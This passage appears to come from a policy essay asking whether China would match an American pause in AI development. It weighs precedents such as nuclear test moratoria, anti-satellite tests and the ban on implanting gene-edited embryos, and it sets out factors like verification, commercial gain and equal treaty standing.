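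China showed a different kind of restraint with the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation. It became interested in the weapon in 1977, when American plans to deploy one in Europe caused an outcry. The United States postponed deployment the next year, but China kept developing the bomb and tested a design in 1988. Ray finds no evidence that China ever deployed it. He calls this a "technology reserve", meaning that a country masters a technology and puts off deciding whether to use it. If Beijing treated AI the same way, Chinese companies might train very capable models and keep them out of public use, which would do little to reassure anyone worried about what happens inside the laboratories.

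### Anti-satellite tests

In January 2007, China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving at least 3,400 pieces of debris, according to a resolution in the U.S. Congress. The United States shot down a failing satellite in 2008, and in April 2022 it pledged to stop destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. By October 2023, 37 countries had made the same pledge, but China, Russia and India, the only other countries to have carried out such tests, had not (Sooi 2023, *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*).

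China also voted against a resolution supporting the pledge, which the UN General Assembly adopted by 155 votes to 9 in December 2022. Its diplomats objected that the pledge was not legally binding and still let countries develop, produce, deploy and use the weapons. They called it "military protection first, arms control later". The United States had indeed given up little, since it had already shown that it could destroy a satellite.

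A Chinese interviewee told Sooi that it is very hard for China to support any American initiative in the present political climate. The interviewee also said that a country under severe threat might want to carry out a test as a warning, so the option has value even if China has no plans to use it. China is not known to have destroyed another satellite since 2007, 15 years before the American pledge. It probably stopped because of international criticism and the danger of debris to its own satellites. Judging China only by its vote would miss this restraint, but China could destroy satellites again without breaking a promise.

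### Editing human embryos

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to protect them from HIV. Most scientists considered this dangerous and unnecessary. In 2015, an international summit co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences had concluded that it would be irresponsible to create such babies yet, and the US Congress had barred regulators from considering trials. Chinese rules from 2003 already forbade the practice in fertility treatment but did not make it a crime.

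More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui within days. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. A year later, China made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, with a sentence of up to seven years in the worst cases. Laboratory research on embryos remained legal.

China now has stricter criminal penalties for creating gene-edited babies than the United States. But its law followed the scandal over He Jiankui's work in Shenzhen, which had embarrassed the Chinese government, rather than a decision by the US government. Shared scientific norms may have helped by making it obvious to Chinese scientists that He had done something wrong. China also gave up very little, since the practice had no military use and no large company was selling it.

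### How China answered American advances in AI

The table lists three American advances in AI and one set of American restrictions. AlphaGo counts as American here because Google owns DeepMind, the London laboratory that built it.

| American move | What China did next | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| **AlphaGo** beats leading Go players (March 2016, May 2017) | National AI plan (July 2017) | AI among the priorities of the "Internet Plus" policy (July 2015) |
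| **Export controls** on advanced chips (October 2022) | Complaint to the World Trade Organization (December 2022); limits on gallium and germanium exports (August 2023); third state chip fund (2024) | State chip funds of 2014 and 2019 |
| **ChatGPT** (November 2022) | Baidu's Ernie Bot (March 2023); Moonshot and DeepSeek founded (2023); rules for generative AI (August 2023) | Baidu's first ERNIE language model and the founding of Z.ai (both 2019) |
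| **Stargate**, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres (January 2025) | Bank of China promises 1 trillion yuan in financing for AI (January 2025); Alibaba's 380-billion-yuan plan (February 2025) | National AI Industry Investment Fund, set up days before Stargate |

AlphaGo probably raised AI's priority in Beijing. Two professors who had advised the government told The New York Times in 2017 that the match against Lee Sedol had been a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese politicians. But the State Council had made AI a priority eight months before that match, so it would probably have produced some kind of national plan anyway.

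Some of China's responses to the 2022 chip controls were plainly retaliation. Its drive for self-sufficiency in chips began long before the controls, but they made it more urgent and gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. The controls are the only case in the table in which the US tried to slow China down. China responded by putting more money into chips, and it did not offer to limit AI in return for looser controls.

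Companies' reaction to ChatGPT is the easiest to trace. Baidu already had language models, but it and its competitors rushed to launch chatbots after OpenAI showed how popular one could be. The state reacted too, partly by trying to control the technology. Regulators published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and softened them in the final version.

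Stargate's influence is much harder to separate from that of other events. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day before the Stargate announcement, and either could have encouraged Alibaba to invest. Bank of China announced its plan within days of both, but a state bank surely needs more than a few days to prepare a trillion-yuan programme. Many American commentators would have interpreted almost anything Beijing announced that month as a response to Stargate.

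China reacted to ChatGPT within months but took years to match the moratorium on nuclear testing. The comparison is not quite fair, because Baidu could launch a chatbot without persuading the army or negotiating with sixty countries. Chinese companies also learn more from a new American product, which shows that something works and that people want it, than they would from an American pause. The quick reactions to advances are therefore good evidence that Chinese developers pay attention to American developers, but weaker evidence that they would ignore a slowdown.

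### What separates matched from unmatched restraint?

The table compares the four cases on five factors that might explain China's choices. Several of the entries are matters of judgement.

| | Nuclear tests | Arsenal size | Anti-satellite tests | Embryo editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Did China match the restraint?** | Yes, late | No | In practice, but without a pledge | Yes |
| **Had it finished what it needed?** | Mostly | No | Yes | It needed nothing |
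| **Could others check?** | Large tests only | Partly | Yes | Hardly |
| **Was commercial gain at stake?** | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| **Did a treaty give it equal standing?** | Yes | No | No | There was no treaty |
| **Did it see the danger as its own?** | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

China kept testing nuclear weapons until it had most of what it wanted, so having finished seems to matter a great deal. AI has no obvious finishing point. Beijing may almost have the models it needs if it mainly wants them for offices and factories, but catching up with the United States would take until at least 2029, by the estimate ByteDance's founder gave his staff. Continuing may also become more valuable over time, because a more capable model could help build the next one, whereas a thousandth nuclear test taught designers little. A country would therefore find it harder to decide that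 it had enough.

China's decisions seem to have depended surprisingly little on whether other countries could check its compliance. It banned the implanting of edited embryos, which doctors can do in secret, but refused to promise not to blow up satellites, which would leave debris that other countries could track. When it promised a moratorium on nuclear tests in June 1996, it also sought weaker inspections in the test-ban treaty, which specialists said would make suspicious activity harder to monitor (Los Angeles Times' *China Detonates Nuclear Blast but Vows to Join Ban*). Washington should expect similar bargaining over inspections of data centres.

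Verification matters more for whether restraint lasts. An American official suggested in February that the alleged Chinese nuclear tests had motivated President Trump's call in 2025 to resume American testing. Such suspicion would be more common in AI, because a laboratory can run small experiments without producing anything like the seismic signals that can reveal a nuclear test.

The wording of a promise also matters. In 1997, China told the United States that it would stop selling certain anti-ship missiles to Iran. The CIA reported the next year that the sales had apparently stopped, but Gill and Medeiros cite later allegations that Chinese companies were still supplying missile technology. If an AI agreement covered only the largest training runs, companies could comply and still make progress with smaller models and better methods.

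Commercial gain is the biggest difference between AI and the four cases. Nuclear tests brought in no sales, and money was a reason to stop them. After China announced its moratorium and signed the treaty, Japan began negotiating a loan package of about $5.3 billion with it. If China slowed AI development, Alibaba and Tencent would lose sales or expect to, and provinces would lose investment. The United States could still offer something in return. In 1997, China agreed to cancel a uranium plant and two power reactors it had planned for Iran, and the United States put into effect a civilian nuclear trade agreement that had been dormant since 1985. Access to advanced chips could play a similar role in talks on AI.

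It is easier to give countries equal standing in an agreement than to make them equally capable. The test-ban treaty set the same rule for everyone, and China took part in the negotiations throughout. It accepted the treaty even though this left it with data from 45 tests while the United States had data from more than 1,000. Beijing might therefore accept a cap on training that applied equally to both countries, even while it was still behind. A plan that democracies had drawn up among themselves would look more like the anti-satellite pledge, especially if it came with export controls.

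China also has to believe the danger applies to it. Its leaders have warned about losing control of AI, but the worst known incidents have involved American models. A serious accident at a Chinese developer might do more to change China's policy than an American pause, just as He's experiment changed its policy on embryo editing. Even after that experiment, China took just over two years to make implanting edited embryos a crime, and AI models could improve a great deal over a similar period.

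The table leaves out the isolation China felt in early 1996, when it was the only country still testing nuclear weapons. A pause at OpenAI and Anthropic alone would not recreate that isolation. Google, Meta and xAI would also have to stop, and probably Mistral in France, before other governments could accuse China of being the last country racing.

Four cases are far too few to show which of these factors matters. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, so almost any theory of Chinese behaviour will fit four cases. If we start with no idea how often China matches restraint and count two of the four cases as matches, nuclear tests and embryos, the best estimate for the next case is 50%. The underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. If we also count the anti-satellite case as a match because China stopped in practice, the estimate rises to 67%.

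The calculation also treats the cases as a random sample, which they are not. Adding the treaty banning chemical weapons, which China ratified in 1997, would make its record look better. China's government was also much poorer and more dependent on foreign goodwill when it gave up nuclear testing than it is now. Japan could pressure it then by freezing grants, but no country has that kind of hold over Beijing today, except perhaps the United States through its chips.
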